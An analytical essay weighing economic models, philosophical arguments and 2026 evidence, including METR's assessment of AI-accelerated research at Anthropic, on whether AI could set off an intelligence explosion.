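Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. Growth in technology can stay constant only if A^b grows as fast as L, which requires bg = n. It therefore settles at:

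g = n/b

For the whole American economy, Bloom and his colleagues estimate b at about 3. Research effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year, so the formula gives technological growth of about 1.4 percent a year. If research effort then stopped growing, the level of technology would rise by about 70 percent over the next century instead of quadrupling. Countries have kept n high by sending more people to university and into laboratories, but they cannot do this forever while population growth is slowing.

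Machines could change this, because better technology would then supply more research effort. Let L grow in proportion to A. The formula becomes:

g = cA^(1−b)

where c is a constant. Now the result depends on whether b is above or below 1. The table starts each case with technology at 1 and growth of 10 percent a year.

| Year | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
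| 10 | 4 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 16 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 19 | 400 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 | infinite | 7.4 | 3 | 2.2 |

When b is 0.5, the machines improve faster than the problems get harder, and the curve reaches infinity in year 20. When b is 1, the two effects cancel out and growth stays exponential. When b is above 1, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls. When b is 2, the growth rate falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent by year 20, even though machines do all the research and are three times as good at it as they were at the start.

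Bloom and his colleagues' data fall on both sides of this threshold. In the model, research productivity falls at a rate of b times the growth rate g. For chips, it fell by 6.8 percent a year while density grew by 35 percent, so b is only about 0.2. Moore's law is the most quoted example of ideas getting harder to find, but relative to the progress made, they get harder to find more slowly there than in the other examples.

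Chip research would not necessarily explode if machines took it over, because the threshold of 1 applies only if doubling the technology doubles research effort, and a chip with twice the transistors does not make a researcher, human or artificial, twice as good. If effort rises only as some smaller power of A, b has to be below that power for growth to accelerate. This condition is still fairly easy to meet for chips, where a thousandfold improvement would have to make the machine researchers only a little more than four times as productive. For the economy as a whole, with b near 3, doubling technology would have to multiply research effort more than eightfold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback in AI research would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

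The model also assumes that research requires only research effort, but a chip designer with a good idea still has to wait for a factory to make the chip.

### The slowest step

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and software takes over nine hours of the work. If the software does its part ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours. If it does its part instantly, the job still takes one hour, so the job can become at most ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to question how much speed a computer could gain from extra processors. Automating 99 percent of the job would raise the limit to 100 times, and the limit disappears only when the whole job is automated.

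In a recent example from programming, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If coding became 2.8 times faster, Amdahl's law would give a 30 percent gain in releases when coding is about 36 percent of the work. That share is believable, since programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and agree with one another. But 180 percent is the top of the range, and coding activity isn't the same as coding speed. Some of the extra code may be needlessly long or belong to projects that nobody finishes. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), downloads did not rise to match the increase in releases, which suggests that users' limited attention for new software is another bottleneck.

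Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics, interviewed in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution, but he rejects the growth rates predicted in Silicon Valley because economists think in terms of "O-rings and bottlenecks and weak links". (The O-ring was the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.) His example is medicine, where AI may suggest many compounds against cancer, but each one needs years of clinical trials and a regulator's approval. A government could shorten some of that delay, but a trial that checks whether patients survive five years takes five years.

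Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the research on ideas, modeled weak links across the whole economy with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Machines improve quickly and people slowly, and because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the tasks left to people limit total output. Growth therefore accelerates only slowly. Output is 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration and 19 percent higher by 2060, or roughly half a percentage point of extra growth a year. Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model on past automation, so the result depends on the assumption that AI will spread through the remaining tasks in a similar way.

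Fast progress may also be concentrated in fields whose output the rest of the economy doesn't need much more of. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. It would stay poor because the world buys very little such advice. He thinks an AI industry that excels mostly at mathematics and coding could end up in the same position. As evidence, he notes that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, although he would expect it to if AI made them much more productive. This evidence is weak because if AI does the work in place of programmers, their total pay could stay flat or fall while the amount of software grows rapidly.

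Many people who follow AI closely had expected it to achieve more by now. The economics writer Noah Smith collects some of their reactions in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, written after an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, when productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. Ruxandra Teslo, one of the writers he quotes, blames poor governance and other friction, while others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. If Teslo is right, reformers can remove at least some of the friction and growth would then speed up, but if extra intelligence is worth less and less, removing friction would bring only a one-time gain.

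### Quiggin's knife-edge

A bottleneck matters less if people can work around it by using more of whatever has become cheap. The Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), based his assessment of Kurzweil on this point in *Singularity draft review*. He noticed that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, as long as one would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He thought technical progress outside computing and communications had become very slow.

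Quiggin saw two possible futures for ever-cheaper computing. In one, computers keep doing mostly the same things, faster and at almost no cost. Their contribution to growth then shrinks towards zero, because making a nearly free service even cheaper saves little money. In the other, digital technology takes over one activity after another, as it had already done with music and photography, and each activity then improves at the pace of computing. Quiggin writes that when communications became digital, their rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent.

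Which future arrives depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is exactly 1, total spending doesn't change as the price falls. If the price halves every two years for 20 years, spending on computing quadruples with an elasticity of 1.2 and falls to a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because only a value very close to 1 keeps the balance between computing and everything else.

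Quiggin could think of one reason why the elasticity might stay close to 1. In weather forecasting, steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. If each extra day of reliable forecast needed ten times as much computing, making computing a thousand times cheaper would add three days. This is the diminishing-returns objection applied to the use of computers instead of to research.

His own example is now evidence against him, or at least against the first of the futures he described. A reader had commented that the six-week wait was due to publishing rights, not technology. Amazon released the Kindle e-reader two years later, and anyone in Australia can now download Kurzweil's book in about a minute, though reading it takes as long as it did in 2005.

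Quiggin returned to his review in October 2026, when he read a discussion of AI and economic growth and realised he had already worked out the relevant analysis. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) says that Kurzweil's book anticipated nearly all of the claims now in circulation. The subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, forever 20 years away. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, who has not changed his dates. Human-level AI was 24 years away on his schedule when Quiggin wrote the review and is now three years away.

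A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) considered whether demand for AI will grow fast enough, as its price collapses, to repay the companies now building data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work alone, he expects society to gain a good deal, but investors to lose most of their money and the building boom to stop. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible, citing signs that spending on AI use had levelled off, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

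Hanson also writes that AI companies' revenue has reached a plateau. Any plateau must be recent. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A report the month before had put it a little above $40 billion. A few months of flat spending can't establish how strongly demand responds to price, because customers need time to find new uses for a product that has just become cheap.

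### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned the question of substitution into a set of tests. All production needs some information and some of what he calls "stuff", meaning labour, energy and materials. Consumers can't eat electronic output, he notes. So the fall in the cost of computing, which he puts at 53 percent a year since 1940, need not affect overall growth.

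Substitution can happen on the demand side, as consumers move towards goods whose prices are falling. If they move readily enough, the fast-improving goods come to dominate spending, and growth rises towards the rate of the information sector but not above it, so this route never produces a singularity. Nordhaus examined American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Communications and other information products did gain share, but he found no consistent sign of elastic demand among them.

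Production is where growth could run away. Suppose firms can easily replace workers with computers, so that the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1. As computing gets cheaper, firms use so much more of it that its share of all costs approaches 100 percent. Output then depends almost entirely on machines, and machines are something the economy can make more of. With A now standing for the efficiency of the machines and K for their number:

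Y = cAK and K' = sY

Here Y is output, c is a constant and s is the share of output that goes into building new machines. Together these give K'/K = scA, so the stock of machines grows at a rate proportional to their efficiency. If efficiency improves by 10 percent a year, that growth rate also rises by 10 percent a year, without limit, which produces the "double" exponential curve that Kurzweil drew.

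Nordhaus was surprised enough by this result to check it with a simulation. With 10 percent annual improvement, a constant number of workers and an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Almost all income goes to the owners of machines, but wages also soar because total income becomes so large.

He then looked for signs of this in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

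| What an approaching singularity predicts | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| A rising share of income for capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| An accelerating rise in capital relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
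| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, but far from dominant | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computers in other industries | No broad sign of them | Negative |

In the simulation, annual growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. Nordhaus extended the recent trend in that share and estimated that it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test implied that the singularity was more than a century away.

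Later data change this very little. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of income in American business outside farming fell to about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, leaving 46 percent for everything else. At the pace Nordhaus assumed, the non-labour share would reach 80 percent in the late 2090s, almost exactly when he expected. Current spending on data centres must be raising the share of information capital, a test that was already positive. Productivity growth has picked up somewhat since 2014, but not enough to count as long-run acceleration.

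The tests are better evidence about the present than about when a singularity might occur. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson points out that growth in Nordhaus's simulation accelerates even though innovation never does. This acceleration takes decades to become dramatic, so an economist early in that process could run the tests and find little sign of it. Extending the trend in capital's share in a straight line is also hard to defend, because the theory being tested predicts that change will speed up.

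The elasticity is the weakest part of the argument, because economists estimate it from decades when computers could not do most of what workers do. Nordhaus himself sees no reason why it should stay constant. In his example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Almost all past data come from changes that reduced the number of workers without eliminating them.

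### Could growth become explosive?

The fullest reply to economists who expect steady growth is *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At that pace, the economy would double in less than three years.

He argues that growth of 2 or 3 percent a year looks normal only if we consider just the past two centuries. Over thousands of years growth sped up, and many economists explain this with the feedback loop that von Foerster and his colleagues had in mind: more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a company that earns more can build more of them.

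This avoids much of the problem that Bloom and his colleagues found. In the earlier table, research effort grew only because each machine got better. If the economy also uses its output to build more machines, effort can grow much faster than technology does. In Nordhaus's equation, the stock of machines grows at a rate proportional to A. If that rate starts at 5 percent a year, it reaches 10 percent when technology has doubled and 20 percent when technology has doubled again. Harder ideas delay each doubling, but research effort grows faster and faster in the meantime. In this simple version, growth eventually accelerates whatever the value of b.

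Some inputs, however, such as land and certain minerals, can't be multiplied. If research gets a fixed share of output and each input's share of income stays constant, growth accelerates only when the fixed inputs earn less than 1/b of all income, or one third if b is 3. Land and natural resources earn much less than that in rich countries today, so the condition would seem easy to meet if shares stayed constant. Economists who stress weak links deny that they would. When everything else becomes cheap, the scarce input takes a growing share of income, as housing has done in cities where building is restricted.

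Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch, weighed these arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They give three reasons to expect explosive growth: a workforce that can expand with output, how fast that workforce could expand, and a one-time jump in production if automation happens quickly. They also consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive on their own. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence is unwarranted. They are least sure about how strictly governments would regulate AI, how tight the physical bottlenecks are, what superhuman abilities would be worth and how fast automation could go.

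This is much more cautious than Kurzweil, and it depends mostly on the condition that AI replaces labour broadly. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what happens once AI can do nearly everything, whereas Jones and Tonetti ask how the economy reaches that point. Both accounts are compatible with a slow acceleration until 2060 and an explosion some time afterwards.

Smith doubts that a smooth rise in AI's abilities would produce a smooth rise in growth. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he argues that a technology does little for an industry until it is good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity in that industry then rises very quickly and soon levels off, as happened with electrification, so each invention sets off many small local singularities. National growth would be only decent if industries reached that point one at a time over several decades,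 but it would look something like an explosion if AI became good enough for most of them within a few years.

National growth rates so far don't show which view is right, because neither side expects much acceleration while people still do most of the work. Task-level evidence is more informative, and for now it supports the bottleneck view. Even in programming, where AI has advanced furthest, a near-tripling of activity produced less than a third more releases. Under Amdahl's law, though, the last steps to be automated matter most. Automating the first 90 percent of a job makes it ten times faster, and automating the next 9 percent makes it ten times faster again.

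## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Automating the last steps would matter more in AI research than in any other job, because AI that does this research could produce AI that does it better. Good inferred an intelligence explosion from this loop in a single sentence. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split the inference into separate premises, so that critics can say which one they think is false.

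### Chalmers's chain

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person. "AI++" is a superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
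3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a superintelligence in 2200 would fit Chalmers's argument but not Kurzweil's forecast. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The argument makes an exception for defeaters, but it would still be wrong if each improvement made the next one too hard to find, because that difficulty is not a defeater.

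Chalmers has two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings in software. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. These are reasons to think human-level AI is possible, but they give little basis for predicting when it will arrive. Biologists mapped the 302 nerve cells of a roundworm in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Developers made little use of either approach in building the systems that have come closest to human level, which they trained mostly on human writing.

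Getting from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because having more children doesn't produce more intelligent ones. Copying a brain may not be extendible either, because a perfect copy doesn't show how to improve on the original. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can add data, enlarge the model or change the algorithm.

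To get from AI+ to superintelligence, the machines must repeat the step many times. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Intelligence then doubles about every seven generations and grows nearly 14,000-fold after a hundred. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. If a 10 percent gain led to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain would level off at about 21 percent, much as in Walsh's example of halving improvements.

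To support the thesis, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. But Turing also had a good deal of recent mathematics to draw on, and teams of engineers to build the machines. The comparison also covers only one step within the human range, while the argument requires a long series of steps beyond it.

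Chalmers avoids the objection that people and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. He restates the argument for any capacity that lets people or machines build systems with more of it, provided other important abilities increase along with it. But machines might become better and better at designing machines without improving much at medicine or law.

He also separates an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which human-level machines would design faster computer chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years. By then the machines would be unboundedly fast but no more intelligent than when they started.

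### Faster, cleverer and better at designing

Walsh answers the appeal to speed by adapting Vinge's idea that a dog still wouldn't play chess if it thought faster. He adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which faster processing may not replace. This is a good objection to anyone who expects intelligence to come from hardware alone, but the machines in a speed explosion start at human level. A chemist who thought a hundred times faster would do a century of thinking in a year, although the experiments would take as long as before. Reasoning models have also weakened the objection a little, since working in many steps often lets them solve problems they would get wrong if they had to answer at once.

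Walsh also objects that writers such as Bostrom treat human intelligence as a tipping point, when it is only part of a spectrum running from cockroaches through mice to people. One reply is that people are special because only they can design new intelligences. Walsh says this assumes the conclusion, since people may be clever enough to build a superhuman machine but not one that can start an intelligence explosion. He is right that nobody has shown where the threshold lies. But the argument only requires a threshold that people can reach, and Walsh accepts that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point.

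Walsh puts more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being able to get better at it. Chalmers had written that people would probably be able to improve a learning algorithm soon after it produced human-level AI. Walsh questions this. A neural network that learns to recognise speech does not also learn to design neural networks, and by 2016 people had made every improvement to the algorithms. People also find it hard to improve their own learning. Raw scores on IQ tests have risen only slowly over the past century.

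Designing learning algorithms is itself a task, though, and a machine can improve at it as at any other. A program can train two versions of its successor and keep the better one, while a person can't edit a brain and compare the result with the original. This objection has weakened more than Walsh's others now that AI systems write code for AI companies and run some of their experiments, but part of it still holds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that outside reviewers had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to training on its own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

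### Limits, and the burden of proof

Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Walsh mentions physical limits, such as the speed of light, and limits that emerge from complexity, such as the 100 to 250 stable relationships people seem able to maintain. He adds that the computation some problems require grows too quickly for faster computers to keep up. A program that finds the shortest route through 20 cities by trying every order could handle only 22 cities in the same time on a machine a thousand times faster.

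In practice, nobody solves the problem that way. Programs use shortcuts to find very good routes through thousands of cities, as Walsh acknowledges, though he thinks there are limits to how good shortcuts can be. The same mathematical limits apply to people, so they can't keep machines from overtaking us. Walsh says the limit could be close to human ability or far above it. As with the S-curves, a limit matters to the argument only if someone can say roughly where it is.

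In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, attacks the growth assumption more directly. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds average human intelligence by orders of magnitude. His five reasons for doubt include that ideas get harder to find, that slow steps hold up fast ones, and that physical resources run out. He also argues that exponential improvements in hardware have produced much slower improvements in what computers can do. Chess programs, for example, gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubles.

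Thorstad's conclusion from chess depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If doubling computing power adds 60 points, it multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.4. Measured in odds, performance therefore also grows exponentially, but more slowly than the hardware. Thorstad still has a good point, because gains that shrink as they pass through the loop of self-improvement can prevent an explosion even if they never reach zero, but he has not shown that they shrink enough to do so.

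His remaining reason is that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has supplied it. Williams starts from the same principle, since believers predict that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years. It is fair to demand such evidence from someone who expects superintelligence next year, but Chalmers needs much less because he allows centuries. Williams also thinks that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive.

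### Intelligence outside the head

François Chollet, then an AI engineer at Google, denied that general intelligence exists. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is always tied to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Most of what makes people capable lies outside their brains, in language, books, tools and institutions, and a person born with the same brain 10,000 years ago would have achieved far less. He concluded that a cleverer brain alone would not cause an intelligence explosion, because inventions are the product of a whole civilisation.

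That same year, Yudkowsky replied that human brains evolved on the savannah, yet people went on to land on the Moon. An intelligence shaped by one environment can therefore still work in very different ones. Chollet's argument about culture is stronger, but it is still weak when applied to present systems. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can use the same software tools as their designers, so they start with access to much of what civilisation has produced.

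Chollet also pointed out that science has long been improving itself. Better instruments and theories help scientists make further discoveries, yet the overall pace has stayed fairly steady although the number of scientists has grown exponentially. This is the best evidence in his essay, and it is much the same as the economists' evidence on research productivity. The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because the number of scientists can't respond quickly to new discoveries. Training a scientist takes about 25 years from birth, while a company with enough chips can start another copy of a trained AI system in minutes.

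### Whether machines can be intelligent at all

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, rejected the argument's first step. In his best-known thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are perfect, but he understands nothing, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that computers have no beliefs or desires of their own, so fear of their malice was misplaced.

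Even if Searle was right, a machine could design a better chip without understanding chips, and a machine running on that chip could then design a better one still. Chalmers therefore defines intelligence by what a system can do and leaves consciousness aside. Searle's argument matters a great deal for whether a superintelligence would have experiences or deserve moral consideration, but it does not weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion.

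In *AI* (2016), Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, considered human-level machines possible in principle but very unlikely in practice. She later argued that computers have no needs, so nothing matters to them. Even if that is true, a company might still give an AI system the goal of improving the next one. The breadth of language models has made her doubt that human-level machines would be built look less secure than it did in 2016, though she could fairly have replied that writing about a subject is easier than dealing with it in practice.

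### Companies' own figures

Good started from a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, but recent versions of his argument require a much less capable machine. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from an AI system that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research, from choosing questions to training the next system.

It is hard to judge how close the companies are to building one, because most of the evidence comes from them. Every figure in this table comes from Anthropic or its staff.

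| Self-reported measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's merged code that Claude writes | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of its AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI | About 6 times, a few months before October 2026 | About 12 times, October 2026 |

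AI could write a large share of code without adding much progress, as the slower growth in software releases suggests. The figure for research that Claude leads is more relevant, but Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

The productivity figure is the least reliable of the three. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at answering them. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Both the tools and the programmers' skill with them have improved since then, but there is no reason to think that programmers have become better at judging their own productivity.

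Code output gives a slightly better estimate. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in it, and in a July note METR (2026) calculated the effect on a researcher who used to spend half their time coding. In a common economic model, the researcher's total output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it is padding, the useful increase in code is fourfold and total output doubles.

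On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range had needed human intervention. Such a system is still a long way from one that designs its own successor.

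The same month, more than 20 researchers published a paper on how quickly AI might take over research. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Exame, they estimate that by mid-2028 AI could do research projects lasting months, though they call their extrapolations tentative. Hinton and Bengio have no product to sell, so the paper is hard to dismiss as marketing. But it extrapolates from a trend, so it adds little independent evidence that the trend will continue.

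### Two years of progress in one

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders a better look at Anthropic's progress. It draws on about eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

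METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of that came from AI assisting people, though The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

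A new training method could also double the pace without any loop. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models plausibly explain that earlier acceleration, but they explain the one METR measured less well. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, so most of METR's baseline period already includes such models.

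METR also acknowledged that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The true acceleration could instead be larger than the index shows. The most serious problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about why progress sped up.

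METR's independence makes its findings more credible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free access to their models. METR also does not seem to have found what it hoped to find. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

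Mowshowitz also traces the estimate's rise from at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's September documentation for Opus 5.5, to 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models. Someone looking only at the released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends most on systems the public can't examine.

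### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in a single year, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Sceptics of a runaway could cite this estimate as evidence from a company with reason to emphasise its progress.

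That evidence has not lasted. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the unredacted August report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold on its own.

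Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But Anthropic's claim to have met the threshold is partly a forecast, and the company has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies have a legal duty not to mislead investors in documents for such sales, but also a commercial reason to appear to be pulling ahead. METR has examined only the observed part of the claim, a nearly twofold speed-up.

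### From a faster pace to a runaway

An intelligence explosion would require the pace of progress to keep rising, not just to double once. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the pace may keep rising very quickly. She first asks how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Suppose better software and more computing power each account for half of AI progress. To double the overall pace while computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes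 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If AI already speeds researchers up tenfold and keeps improving, she thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

She notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR regards those reports as very weak evidence, so the agreement adds little support. On her assumptions, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress. Quadrupling the pace would require AI to multiply labour 30 to 50 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI could reach that level soon if its help doubled every few months, as the staff estimates imply, but that growth rate comes from the same weak evidence.

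Whether the loop keeps accelerating therefore depends on how strong it is at each turn. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill modeled this with seven other economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a note on the paper for METR (2026), they avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply it to any feedback at all and others only to fully autonomous growth. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They write that the least certain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Progress could stall for lack of data or computing power, or because AI turns out to be good at only some parts of research. They found none of these possibilities overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, though they call their own numerical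 estimates "very loose".

Naam is more definite. He combined a model of the loop with current data, some of it from OpenAI, and concluded in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth. He thinks progress keeps getting harder, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace.

A simple equation gives an idea of what his estimate implies. Let g₀ be the pace of progress without help from AI, and let f be the fraction of each gain that comes back as a further gain:

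g = g₀ + fg, so g = g₀/(1 − f)

If f reaches 1, every gain produces another of the same size, so no steady pace is possible. Naam's estimate, on the most natural reading, puts f between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster than without AI. The table uses the same equation for METR's range, with AI accounting for 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR estimates.

| Total speed-up | Speed-up due to AI | f | How much stronger the loop must become |
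|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Naam's estimate fits the low end of METR's range, but METR's central figure more than halves the distance to a self-sustaining loop. The equation is crude because it treats f as fixed, although AI's share of the work has been growing, and ignores the time each turn of the loop takes. It also assumes that AI contributed nothing to the baseline, which is not quite true by 2025.

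Naam published his estimate six weeks before METR's report and had no access to the unreleased models. In one heading, he wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, which now looks wrong for at least one company. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. His case that the loop has not yet begun to run away still holds, since even the highest speed-up in METR's range leaves f at about 0.6.

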